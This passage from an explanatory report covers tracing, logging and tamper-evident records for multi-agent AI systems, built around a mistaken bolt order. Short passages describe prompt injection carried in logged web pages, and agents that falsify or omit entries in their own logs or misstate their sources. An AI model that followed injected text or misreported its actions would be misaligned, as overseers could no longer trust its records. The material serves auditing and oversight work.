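| New | Support | An item's content justifies a claim or an action | Judgment, or the agent's own report |
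| New | Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Judgment, or the agent's own report |

The stricter relations also show which documents affected the result. In PROV, an activity that used ten documents has ten links of the same kind. With the stricter relations, if only one of those documents affected the result, the activity has ten Use links but only one Depend-on link.

Unlike influence, support does not require an agent to have used the item. For example, a page that lists €18 for a box of 100 supports that price even if no agent ever read it.

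The claim that the research agent caused the overcharge is, like Depend-on, about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A log records only what did happen, so Wang and colleagues class every claim of responsibility as an inference, even when the log is complete.

They advise a firm with a limited budget to log at the level of steps and spend the rest on the ability to rerun steps and on clear rules for judging support, because finer logging provides neither. This advice is sensible for the firm's own agents, but not for the supplier's.

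The list has no relation for responsibility when one agent delegates to another, and none that links an action to the policy that permitted it. Wang and colleagues leave both open as possible additions. The scheme as a whole is also largely untested. Each benchmark in their catalogue labels at most one of the nine relations, so none can measure how reliably people or models would reconstruct a full graph.

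### Tracing the wrong price back

In this version of the purchase, the planner asked for the price of a box of 100. The research agent received both today's price page and a memory note from March. Each line below is an item, and the items indented under it are the inputs to the step that produced it.

```
"Expected cost €240"                          buying agent
└─ "Order 20 boxes of 100 at €12"             planner
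   ├─ "20 boxes of 100 bolts"                 purchase request
   └─ "€12"                                   research agent
      ├─ "Price of a box of 100 bolts?"       planner
      │  └─ "20 boxes of 100 bolts"           purchase request
      ├─ "Box of 50: €12. Box of 100: €18."   price page, today
      └─ "Box of 100 bolts: €12."             memory note
         └─ "Box of 100: €12."                price page, March
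```

The firm starts from the €240. The buying agent multiplied correctly, since 20 times €12 is €240. The 20 matches the purchase request, so the mistake is in the €12. The planner copied that figure unchanged from the research agent, whose model call had three inputs. One was the planner's question, which gives the right box size and no price, so the planner did not cause the mistake. The other two inputs both contain "€12".

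If the agent relied on the note, the price was correct in March but is now out of date, and the firm should put expiry dates on such notes. If it relied on the page, it read the line for the wrong box, and an expiry date wouldn't help. The graph narrows the search to one step and two sources, but comparing the texts can't show which source the agent relied on, because both contain the figure.

The firm could repeat the research agent's call with and without the note, but as with the faulty summary, that would show only a general tendency.

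The firm can also follow the graph in the other direction, from the note to every other run that used it, and so find any other orders based on the March price.

### What to record for each message

To build this graph, the firm's software has to attach a small record to each message. For the research agent's answer, it might be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | Research agent |
| Message identifier | msg-4 |
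| Hash of the content | 9f2c… |
| Drew on | msg-3 (question), page-7 (today's price page), note-12 (memory note) |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from the exact text. The same text always gives the same code, and almost any change gives a different one. If the text the planner received has the same hash as the text the research agent sent, nothing altered it in between. A firm that keeps only the hash can check a copy of the message later but can't recover the text. A hash also doesn't prove who sent the message, so messages between firms may need signatures.

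Hashes can't link a message to its source when an agent paraphrases. For example, if the research agent answers "€12 for a box of 50", the planner might tell the buying agent that "boxes cost €12". The second message derives from the first, but their hashes are unrelated, so only the "drew on" field connects them.

Either the agent or the software can fill in that field. If the agent names its own sources, it may name one it didn't use or leave out one it did. If the software lists everything in the model request, the list will contain every source the agent received, including any it ignored.

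Even a correct link doesn't show that the paraphrase was accurate. "Boxes cost €12" derives from the research agent's answer, but that answer doesn't support the claim for boxes of 100. Wang and colleagues describe a badly summarized source as a case of Derive without Support. They also recommend storing how each link was made, because a source that an agent cites is a different kind of evidence from one that a reviewer has checked.

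The firm can avoid some paraphrasing by having its agents pass the price as fields (amount, box size and source identifier) instead of a sentence. The planner could still fill in a field wrongly, but a missing box size would be easy to detect.

### Everything in the context is a possible ancestor

The main weakness of these graphs is that they overstate influence. If the software lists everything an agent received, every item in its context becomes a possible ancestor of its next message. In a group conversation where each agent sees all earlier messages, message $n$ has $n-1$ possible ancestors. A conversation of $N$ messages then has

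$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(n-1) = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

links, or 780 for 40 messages. The last message has links to all 39 others, so the graph adds nothing to the order in time. Graphs like this are most useful when each agent receives only a few items, as the research agent did.

The graph can also omit the real source. If a bolt price came from the model's training, no item in the graph represents that source.

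Narrowing the graph requires a judgment about content, and recent methods use a language model to make it. In *DeFA* (2026), a model first infers rules from the roles and formats of the messages, such as how to pair a request with its reply. It then reads the steps for direct uses of earlier content. For each link, it explains what the earlier step supplied and how the later one used it, so a person can check the link. However, *DeFA* first compresses very long steps. The model has instructions to keep the facts and their sources, but if it drops a box size, the links cannot recover it.

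*ASCon* (2026) gives a model the numbered steps of a run and asks it to link two steps if the later one reuses the earlier one's output, works under a goal or constraint that the earlier one set, or responds to the earlier step. The second condition is broad. The purchase request set the goal for the whole run, so the model could link it to every later step.

Both methods infer the source, and a model could plausibly attribute the research agent's "€12" to either the page or the note. Rerunning the step without one of its inputs tests this more directly, but testing 39 possible ancestors with 100 repeats each would take 3,900 model calls for a single message. The test can also mislead. If the page and the note had both listed €12 for a box of 100, removing either one would probably have left the answer unchanged, which would suggest that the answer depended on neither.

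Wang and colleagues suggest adding a "support candidate" link where content could have passed from a source to a claim but nobody has judged whether the source supports the claim. The label keeps readers from mistaking a possible source for a proven one. In their worked example, 20 links reduce to seven about evidence, and the method adds four candidates. One candidate shows that a memory item may have reached the final answer even though later evidence contradicted it.

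### Authorship carried in the text itself

All these records have to stay with the text they describe. When someone pastes an agent's answer into an email or a report, the identifiers are usually lost. For such cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, a form of watermarking that hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words.

Each agent has a secret key. Before the model picks its next token, the software slightly changes the scores of the possible tokens. Let $L$ be the list of scores, $v_a$ a pattern of positive and negative values that belongs to agent $a$, and $P$ a shuffle of the vocabulary that depends on the agent and the preceding text. In simplified form, the new scores are

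$$\tilde{L} = P^{-1}\big(P(L) + \kappa\, v_a\big)$$

The software shuffles the scores, adds the pattern at a low strength $\kappa$ and reverses the shuffle. This makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. The preceding text determines which tokens go up or down, so the agent's output doesn't consistently favour a fixed set of words.

An auditor who holds all the keys can later look up the pattern value $x_j(a)$ of each token $j$ for each agent $a$, and average it over a window of $w$ tokens:

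$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The average tends to be positive for the agent that wrote the passage and close to zero for the others. The auditor's software splits the text where the leading agent's margin over the runner-up shifts, then assigns each part to the agent with the highest average.

In conversations among four to six agents, all using a small Llama model, the method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 percent of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned at most 32.1 percent correctly from the text alone. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because a simpler statistical method that compared passages with a typical sample for each agent reached 72.9 to 76.6 percent without any watermark. Two existing watermarks, adapted to the task, reached 74.4 to 84.2 percent.

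*When Only the Final Text Survives* also tests whether the recovered names help attribute failures. The test removed the agents' names from logs in Who&When. A small Llama model then looked for the responsible agent and step by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving the section it searched.

| Way of reading | Agent, original log | Agent, names removed | Agent, names recovered | Step, original log | Step, names removed | Step, names recovered |
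|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% | 25.5% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| Halving | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% | 24.0% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The near-zero scores are unsurprising, since a model can't name the responsible agent when the log calls every agent "Agent". Recovering the names restored roughly half of the original accuracy for agents but barely improved accuracy for steps. All three step scores with recovered names are below the 19.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues report for random guessing on the algorithm-built logs, which this test mainly used.

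The watermark did not significantly change the model's accuracy in arithmetic or school mathematics. With only 100 problems each, the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

The signal needs a fairly long passage. A window of 64 tokens worked best, and accuracy fell to about 81 percent with a window of 16. The research agent's "€12" is only a few tokens, far too few to identify its author. A model copying a price also has little choice of token, so a small change in the scores would rarely affect what it writes.

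Rewriting weakens the signal too. Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by 2.4 percent, and translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by 5.3 percent. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unwatermarked text lowered it by 5.6 percent. In these tests the auditor already knew where each agent's passages began and ended, so the losses could be larger in practice.

More fundamentally, the watermark identifies which agent wrote the words, not where the information came from. If the planner rewords the research agent's price, the new sentence carries the planner's signal. In the purchase, the buying agent wrote the whole final report, so an auditor would identify one author but not the source of the €12. The method works better for documents that combine long passages from several agents.

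The method also requires whoever runs each agent to apply the watermark as the text is generated, which takes control over how the model picks tokens. Customers of hosted models usually don't have that control. The auditor needs a register of every agent's key, although keys from uninvolved agents do little harm. Accuracy fell from 86.3 to 86.0 percent when the register held 12 keys and only four agents were active. The method assumes that agents are honest, and the tests did not cover deliberate removal or forgery of the watermark. Anyone who obtained the research agent's key could write text that an auditor would attribute to that agent.

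## How records are thinned out, deleted and protected from change

The firm can trace the €12 to its source only if the spans, the page text and the memory note still exist when someone questions the €360 charge. Records disappear at several points before then, usually because someone wanted to save money or protect privacy.

| Stage | What happens | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Instrumentation writes a span, with or without text | Text that content capture left out |
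| Sampling | Software keeps some traces and drops the rest | Whole runs, or parts of them |
| Redaction | A filter removes or masks sensitive text | Names, numbers and sometimes the faulty value |
| Storage | The firm decides which kinds of record to pay for | Whole categories, such as network logs |
| Retention | The store deletes records after a set period | Everything older than that |
| Investigation | Someone finds a record and relies on it | Its value as evidence, if anyone could have changed it |

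### Sampling before and after the run

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests keeping only a sample of traces when a system produces 1,000 or more a second, or when most of its traffic is healthy and uniform. In a busy system, 1 percent of the traces can represent the rest very accurately. That is enough to estimate averages, such as how long a price lookup usually takes. But an investigator needs the trace of one particular purchase, and if only 1 percent of traces are kept, there is a 99 percent chance that this one was not.

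With head sampling, the system decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, usually based on the trace identifier and a chosen percentage. This is simple and uses few resources, but nobody knows yet whether the run will fail. *Gleaner* (2026), a study of tracing in systems made of many small services, explains that head sampling mostly keeps common, healthy traces and is likely to discard the rare ones in which failures appear.

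Tail sampling selects which traces to keep after most or all of their spans have arrived. A collector, a program that receives spans on their way to the store, holds them in memory and applies rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. SigNoz's *Tail sampling* gives an example configuration in which the collector waits 10 seconds and then keeps any trace with an error status.

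That wait would be too short for the purchase, which took 41 seconds. If the collector counts from the first span it receives, it would probably decide before the buying agent had started, and an error in the order would come too late to affect the decision. According to pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), all spans of a trace must also reach the same collector instance, so a large system that runs several instances needs extra routing.

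Even with a longer wait, the error rule would not save the trace of the wrong order, because no operation in it ended in an error. *Insights Generator* (2026) uses the term "silent failures" for runs that an agent completes but does badly. *Gleaner* criticizes existing tail samplers for relying almost entirely on coarse span information, such as status and duration, which looks normal in a silent failure.

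Suppose a collector keeps every trace with an error and a random share $p$ of the others. If a share $s$ of failed runs produce an error, the share of failed runs that it keeps is

$$s + (1-s)\,p$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$, this is 28 percent. About 71 percent of the stored failures would have an error message, compared with 20 percent of all failures. Someone studying them would conclude that most agent failures produce an error message.

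Sampling is poorly suited to agents. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against it when tracing calls to language models and agents, and OpenTelemetry says it may not be worthwhile for systems that produce no more than tens of small traces a second. A firm that buys bolts a few hundred times a day can keep every trace. A much larger one could keep every trace that contains an order and move the rest to cheaper storage instead of deleting them. A rule that keeps traces that led to a wrong charge would usually fail, because the invoice arrives long after the collector has kept or dropped the trace.

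### When each component decides for itself

Suppose the planner, the research agent and the buying agent run as separate services, and each keeps a random 10 percent of its own traces. The chance that all three keep the same run is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

The firm would have a complete trace for one run in a thousand and nothing for about 73 percent of runs. For the remaining 27 percent, it would have fragments, some of which would look complete.

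The simplest way to keep traces complete is for each component to follow its caller's decision about whether to keep a run. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends this as the default for most systems. If the first component keeps 10 percent of runs, the others keep the same ones, so those runs have complete traces.

A busy component may need a lower rate than the others. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* describes a method that allows this by giving all components the same random number $R$ for each trace, normally the last 56 bits of the trace identifier. A component that wants to keep a share $p$ of traces calculates a threshold:

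$$T = (1-p) \times 2^{56}, \qquad \text{keep the span if } R \ge T$$

When components use a shared number to decide which traces to keep, any trace kept by a component with a low sampling rate is also kept by every component with a higher rate. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a front end that keeps every trace, a storage service that keeps one in ten and a cache that keeps one in a thousand. All three keep the same one trace in a thousand, so that trace is complete. If they decided independently, only one trace in ten thousand would be complete.

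The specification's status is still "Development". Older samplers for different programming languages, or different versions of one sampler, may make different decisions from the same identifier, so a firm that mixes them can still end up with incomplete traces. A shared decision makes the kept traces complete, but sampling at 10 percent still discards the traces of nine in ten silent failures.

### Redaction

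Redaction removes or masks sensitive text, such as names, account numbers and passwords. A firm can redact inside the agent's program, in the collector, or only when someone views the record. Redacting earlier exposes less private data but destroys more evidence, because later systems never receive the original.

Filters remove whatever matches a pattern, which can include the fact an investigator needs. Suppose the firm masks every number of three or more digits to protect account numbers. The stored price page would then read "Box of 50: €12. Box of \*\*\*: €18." and the purchase request would ask for "20 boxes of \*\*\* bolts". An investigator could no longer tell whether the research agent had read the wrong line.

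A filter can replace each sensitive value with a code, using the same code each time that value appears. An investigator can then see that two agents used the same account without learning the account number. Using hashes as the codes is risky when there are few possible values, because anyone can hash every possibility, such as all 10,000 four-digit PINs, and look for a match.

Privacy law can conflict with thorough logging. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows firms to keep personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purpose, and in some circumstances people can demand that a firm erase it. But the firm can't know in advance which text an investigation will need. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited period, and longer once an investigation begins. This is a workable compromise if the initial period is longer than problems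 usually take to surface.

### What logging costs

Many firms discard records to save money. In a survey for Dynatrace's *The State of Log Management 2026* (2026), nearly half of organizations reported discarding or never collecting some logs, and on average they excluded 86 percent of their log data. The survey covered 450 senior leaders responsible for log management at firms with annual revenue of at least $750 million. They estimated that their firms spend nearly $2.5 million a year on logging and that AI workloads had increased log volume by 93 percent in 12 months.

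Dynatrace sells log management and uses the survey's results to argue for buying a single platform like its own. The 86 percent figure applies only to the firms that discard logs. If the others discarded nothing, the average across all firms would be about 43 percent. The survey covers logs of every kind, so it doesn't show how many agent traces firms lose. Much of what they drop may also be repetitive.

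According to Help Net Security's news report on the survey, *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*, the people who delete logs are accountable for spending and often work in a different team from those who investigate. The savings appear in the first team's budget, while the investigators have to deal with the missing evidence months later.

For a small firm, storage cost is a weak reason to discard agent records. All the model calls in the purchase used about 4,400 tokens, or roughly 18 kilobytes of text, so a million such purchases would fill about 18 gigabytes. Long runs take up far more space, because each model request repeats the conversation so far. If each of $n$ steps adds $k$ tokens, the saved requests contain

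$$k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is about 5 million tokens, although the conversation itself has only 100,000. The firm can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once and saving each request as an ordered list of hashes that refer to the pieces. It must then take care that deleting one piece doesn't leave holes in requests it still needs.

### How long the copies last

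Records that a firm has paid for also expire. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, incident responder Brandy Wityak describes firms that searched for their logs for three days, then reported that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. By the time her team arrives, firewall records of connections to AI services are often gone. Investigators could have used those records to check what the agents reported.

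The model provider may have another copy of the requests. The table shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms as of late 2026 and Google's as of April 2026, for customers whose software calls the models directly. It is based on OpenAI's *Your data*, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

| Provider | Default for prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting misuse | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. Stored conversations stay until someone deletes them. Approved customers can choose zero retention |
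| Anthropic | Not kept, except 30 days for "Covered Models" such as Claude Fable 5.1 | Up to two years if safety systems flag the content. Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts stay until the customer deletes them |
| Google (Gemini API) | 55 days | Legal or regulatory disclosures |

Anthropic's pages differ on how long content is kept by default. An older page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, describes deletion within 30 days of receipt, whereas the newer one states that content is not retained, so a customer should assume that nothing remains.

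Providers keep these copies mainly to detect misuse and restrict who can read them, so a customer with a wrong order can't count on getting them. If the supplier's invoice arrives five weeks after the order, a 30-day copy will already have been deleted. OpenAI notes that outside MCP servers follow their own retention policies, so the web tool's records have a separate time limit.

Under zero data retention, the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it returns a response, unless an exception applies. The customer's own log may then be the only copy. Providers have started to limit this because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic has therefore required 30-day retention for its Covered Models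 since June 2026, although *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for some customers.

Both companies are developing ways to keep the data on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version in which automated systems look for patterns across stored requests and OpenAI receives only a limited alert. Customers then investigate using information in their own systems. This protects confidential text but leaves the customer, who may be a party to the dispute, in charge of the evidence.

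### Hash chains

If the firm and its supplier disagree about whether an order was for 20 boxes or 30, each has a reason to edit its log. A tamper-evident log lets someone detect an edit, though it can't prevent one.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. The chain starts from a fixed value $h_0$, which is the word "GENESIS" in the prototype from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

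| $i$ | Entry $e_i$ | $h_i$ | $h_i$ if entry 2 says 30 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner: order 20 boxes | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Buying agent: sent order for 20 boxes | a90b | 3f52 |
| 3 | Supplier's agent: returned an order number | 51d8 | c7e4 |

If someone changes 20 to 30 in the second entry but not the stored hashes, the hash a90b no longer matches the text. The prototype's verifier recalculates the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

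A careful forger would also replace the last two hashes with those in the right-hand column. The altered log would then be consistent, and only someone who had kept the original hash, 51d8, elsewhere could detect the change. That one hash is enough to check every entry, whether the log has three entries or a million.

*VCT* (2026) describes Schneier and Kelsey's scheme for secure logs, which makes forgery harder by adding secret keys that change over time. The logging computer uses its current key to protect an entry, derives the next key from it with a one-way function and deletes the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds only the current key and can't work out the earlier key needed to forge entry 499. A trusted party that kept the first key can recalculate the others and check the log.

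A single chain fits some agent records badly. *VCT* points out that a conversation can branch, for instance when a user returns to an earlier question and continues from there, and that users may legitimately delete parts of it. A chain also puts the actions of parallel agents in one order, even if they happened at the same time.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, a verifier has to process every later entry as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries whose hashes are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the root is

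$$R = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b)\ \|\ H(c \,\|\, d)\big)$$

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the firm shows the entry itself, the hash $d$ and the combined hash $H(a \,\|\, b)$. The verifier calculates $c$ from the entry, combines it with the two hashes and checks that the result equals $R$. The firm doesn't have to reveal the other three entries.

Each level halves the number of hashes, so the proof needs one hash per level. For a million entries,

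$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$$

and a proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each has 32. The firm could thus prove that its log contains an order for 20 boxes without showing the supplier what it pays anyone else.

### Signatures, append-only storage and outside witnesses

A digital signature, unlike a hash, shows who wrote an entry, because only the holder of a private key can produce it and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The firm can sign each entry or just each root, which takes less computation. But if the key is on the same computer as the agent, an intruder who controls that computer can sign false entries.

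Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. This protects the records from agents and employees without special rights, though outsiders still have to trust whoever administers the storage.

The firm can reduce this dependence by regularly giving its latest root to an outside witness, such as a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain (a shared public ledger that no single party can easily rewrite). The witness receives only this short code, not the entries. If the firm later alters anything the root covers, the recalculated root will not match the one given to the witness.

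### A flight recorder for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that combines these methods for agents that use tools. The recorder stores the action a model proposed, any policy checks and human approval, what actually ran and what changed. It also records the sources, the code version and the agent that requested the action. It omits the model's reasoning because reasoning text varies between models and versions and may be private or restricted by contract.

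The recorder links events in a hash chain, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree and sends a root for each group to a blockchain. In a simulated log of 10,000 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each kind of tampering at ten positions:

| Tampering | Detected by chain | Detected by chain and Merkle tree | Detected with blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
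| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing two parties different versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because each entry stores only the hash of the one before it, so no entry stores the hash of the last. It also couldn't expose two versions of a log, since each was internally consistent. The high scores without a blockchain depend on the forger not recalculating the log's hashes and roots. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them, and the altered log would pass every internal check.

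The protection adds little delay compared with a model call, which usually takes seconds. The complete system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The increase is about 27 microseconds, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full 48 as added time. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a group and sign its root. Most of these tests used simulated events, but five real runs of SWE-Agent showed the same pattern.

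Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that, at the prices they assumed, recording the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They argue that only a public blockchain allows neutral checking when the parties have not agreed on a witness beforehand. This argument is good when the dispute is between strangers, but a firm and its regular supplier can name a timestamping service in their contract. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper and simpler, though they did not build or test the alternatives.

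Named fields may help an investigator more than the cryptography does. In a simulated incident, a text search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the recorder's policy field returned just that one.

### Erasing an entry without breaking the chain

Deleting an entry from an append-only log breaks the chain, which can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. The usual solution is to keep only hashes and basic details in the chain and to store the text elsewhere, encrypted. The firm can then destroy the key, which makes the text unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

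In the flight recorder, the firm derives a key for each group of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the group's key. Deleting an event's key doesn't erase the event while the group's key exists, because the firm can derive the event's key again. Destroying the group's key would make all 100 events in the group unreadable, so the firm would first have to re-encrypt any it wants to keep. Even then, anyone with the master secret could derive the group's key again, so erasure also requires a plan for the master secret.

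Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person. An entry that no longer has any text could well identify someone if it still shows who approved an order at 10:02.

### Intact records can be false or incomplete

If the research agent writes "page lists €12 for a box of 100" when the page lists €18, a hash chain will preserve the false statement. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same limit in their recorder. Once an intruder fully controls the computer, later entries can't be trusted, and the log protects only the earlier ones.

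These methods also do not show that a log is complete. All the hashes still match if an action bypasses the recorder or someone suppresses an event before it enters the chain. Similarly, a chain built from a 10 percent sample passes every check although 90 percent of the runs are absent. Numbering events before any sampling or filtering makes gaps visible, but only if the component that assigns the numbers is trustworthy and receives every event.

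A log that nobody has altered can still mislead the software that reads it. Help Net Security warns that false or injected log entries could steer an AI agent that acts on logs. For example, if an agent reads a supplier's web page containing instructions addressed to AI systems, an accurate log of the page's text will include those instructions, and a model that later reads the log to investigate a failure may follow them.

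### A recorder the agent cannot write to

An agent that can write to its own log can omit an action or describe it falsely, and investigators of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face found falsified records. The firm should therefore keep at least one record that its agents can't write to. A tool gateway can produce this record if it runs under a separate account, sends its entries to another computer and uses a signing key that the agents can't read. The gateway should also be the agents' only route to the tools, so that they can't bypass it.

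Anthropic applies this principle to its own staff. When a reviewer opens a customer's retained conversation, the access is recorded in a log that reviewers "cannot suppress or modify". Anthropic calls this log tamper-proof but does not explain how it works, so customers cannot check the claim.

An outsider has the same difficulty with the firm's gateway, because the firm could have switched it off or altered it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in protected hardware that can certify which code it is running, so that a third party could check that code against a published version. They have not built this, and it would still miss anything that happened outside the gateway.

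The agent's own account is still worth keeping, because it may give a reason for an action, which a gateway cannot observe. An investigator can compare the two records action by action:

| Agent's own log | Gateway's record | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Order for 20 boxes | Order for 20 boxes | What happened after the order left the firm |
| Order for 20 boxes | Order for 30 boxes | The agent's report, or software between the agent and the gateway |
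| Order for 20 boxes | No order | An invented action, or a route around the gateway |
| No order | Order for 20 boxes | An omission by the agent, or another program using its account |
| No order | No order | Outside evidence, such as the supplier's invoice |

Agreement between the agent's record and the gateway's is strong evidence only if the two have separate origins. If the gateway copied its entry from the agent's report instead of from the request it forwarded, the two would agree even when the report was wrong. Both records also have to survive until the investigation. If the firm keeps agent logs for a year but gateway logs for only two weeks, it will have only the agent logs when it investigates anything older than two weeks.

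## Tracing messages between organizations

The buying firm can compare its agents' logs with its gateway's because it controls both. The supplier runs its agent on its own computers, keeps its own records and has its own interest in who pays the €360. To compare the two firms' records, an investigator must first know which entries describe the same message.

### The Trace Context header

Every web request includes headers, short lines of information about the message. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header called `traceparent`, which lets tracing products from different companies follow the same request. This is one of its examples:

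```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | Version of the format |
| Trace identifier | `4bf9…4736` | The whole trace |
| Parent identifier | `00f0…02b7` | The caller's current operation, normally a span |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded its side |

When the supplier's tracing software receives a valid header, it gives its own spans the same trace identifier and records the buying agent's span as its first span's parent. If the supplier's agent then calls a warehouse system, the software sends the same trace identifier, with its own current span as the parent. The warehouse's spans then point back to the supplier's, and the supplier's to the buyer's. If the header is missing or invalid, the software starts a new trace.

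A second header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries from different tracing products, newest first. Each product can record its position in the trace in its own format. If the buyer and the warehouse use one product and the supplier uses another, the warehouse's product can still find the entry the buyer's product added.

The supplier's spans go to the supplier's store and the buyer's spans go to the buyer's, and neither header moves records between them. Only someone who can search both stores can see the complete trace.

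The flag in the last field doesn't oblige the supplier to record anything either. W3C treats it as a recommendation because the caller might be malicious or have a bug, or the supplier might be too busy to record every request.

### Where the chain breaks between firms

A firm can have good reasons to ignore a trace identifier from outside. If a public service continues every trace it receives, a hostile caller can set the "sampled" flag on each request and run up the service's tracing bill. The caller can also reuse one identifier for unrelated requests, which mixes their data together. A shared identifier also creates a privacy risk, because the receiver can link several requests from one transaction and guess who is behind them. W3C calls this risk theoretical and asks firms to restart traces as rarely as possible. It also advises them to keep confidential information out of `tracestate`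 or remove that header from requests to outside systems.

A supplier that starts a new trace instead of continuing the buyer's can still link the two. In OpenTelemetry, a span in one trace can store a link to a span in another, so the supplier could keep the buyer's identifier as a reference without letting the buyer decide what gets recorded.

| Break | In the purchase | What may still connect the records |
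|---|---|---|
| Header removed or ignored | The supplier's spans have a new trace identifier | A stored link, or the order number that the supplier returned |
| Separate sampling and deletion | The buyer keeps traces for a year, the supplier for 30 days | Orders and invoices, which firms usually keep for longer |
| Different identifiers | The buyer's "PO-118" is the supplier's "88213" | One message that contains both numbers |
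| Clocks disagree | The supplier seems to receive the order before the buyer sends it | Matched records of sending and receiving |
| Confidential content | Each firm confirms that a message existed but won't show it | Hashes, signed receipts or a neutral reviewer |

These breaks can combine. If the buyer and supplier each sample traces independently, the supplier may have dropped the one trace the buyer kept, and may have deleted the rest by the time the invoice arrives.

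### Ordering events when clocks disagree

The order of events can decide a dispute, for example about whether a cancellation came before the goods left the warehouse. Each firm's timestamps come from its own clock. If the buyer's clock is within $\varepsilon_b$ of the true time and the supplier's is within $\varepsilon_s$, two timestamps $t_b$ and $t_s$ show which event came first only when

$$|t_b - t_s| > \varepsilon_b + \varepsilon_s$$

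Suppose each clock is accurate to within half a second. The buyer logs a cancellation at 10:02:05.0, and the supplier logs the dispatch at 10:02:05.6. The gap is 0.6 seconds, but the clocks' combined error could be a full second, so either event may have come first.

Messages can show which events came first even when the organizations' clocks disagree, because nobody can receive a message before someone sends it. Everything the buying agent did before it sent the purchase order happened before everything the supplier's agent did after receiving it. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Leslie Lamport, 1978) builds a general method on this fact.

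An exchange of messages also limits how far apart the clocks can be:

| Event | Buyer's clock | Supplier's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier changes its price | | 10:02:04.2 |
| Buyer sends the order | 10:02:05.0 | |
| Supplier receives the order | | 10:02:04.7 |
| Supplier sends an order number | | 10:02:09.7 |
| Buyer receives the order number | 10:02:11.0 | |

According to the timestamps, the order arrived 0.3 seconds before the buyer sent it. The supplier's clock must therefore be at least 0.3 seconds behind the buyer's. The reply left at 09.7 and arrived at 11.0, so the supplier's clock can't be more than 1.3 seconds behind. If $\theta$ is the amount by which it is behind, and $t_1$ to $t_4$ are the four message times in the order they happened,

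$$t_1 - t_2 \le \theta \le t_4 - t_3, \qquad 0.3 \le \theta \le 1.3$$

The price change therefore happened between 10:02:04.5 and 10:02:05.5 on the buyer's clock. It came before the supplier received the order, since the supplier's clock timed both events. But the buyer sent the order at 10:02:05.0, so the change may have come before or after that. These records are enough to determine which price applies if the contract fixes the price when the order arrives, but not if it fixes the price when the buyer sends the order.

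The method requires a reliable match between the two records of each message and assumes that nobody adjusted either clock during the exchange. It also can't determine the order of events at the two firms when no message connects those events.

### What agent protocols carry

In the purchase, the research agent may reach an outside web tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the buying agent may reach the supplier's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for agents that different organizations build and run. The table compares the July 28, 2026 revision of MCP, described in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), with A2A's specification and guidance.

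| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
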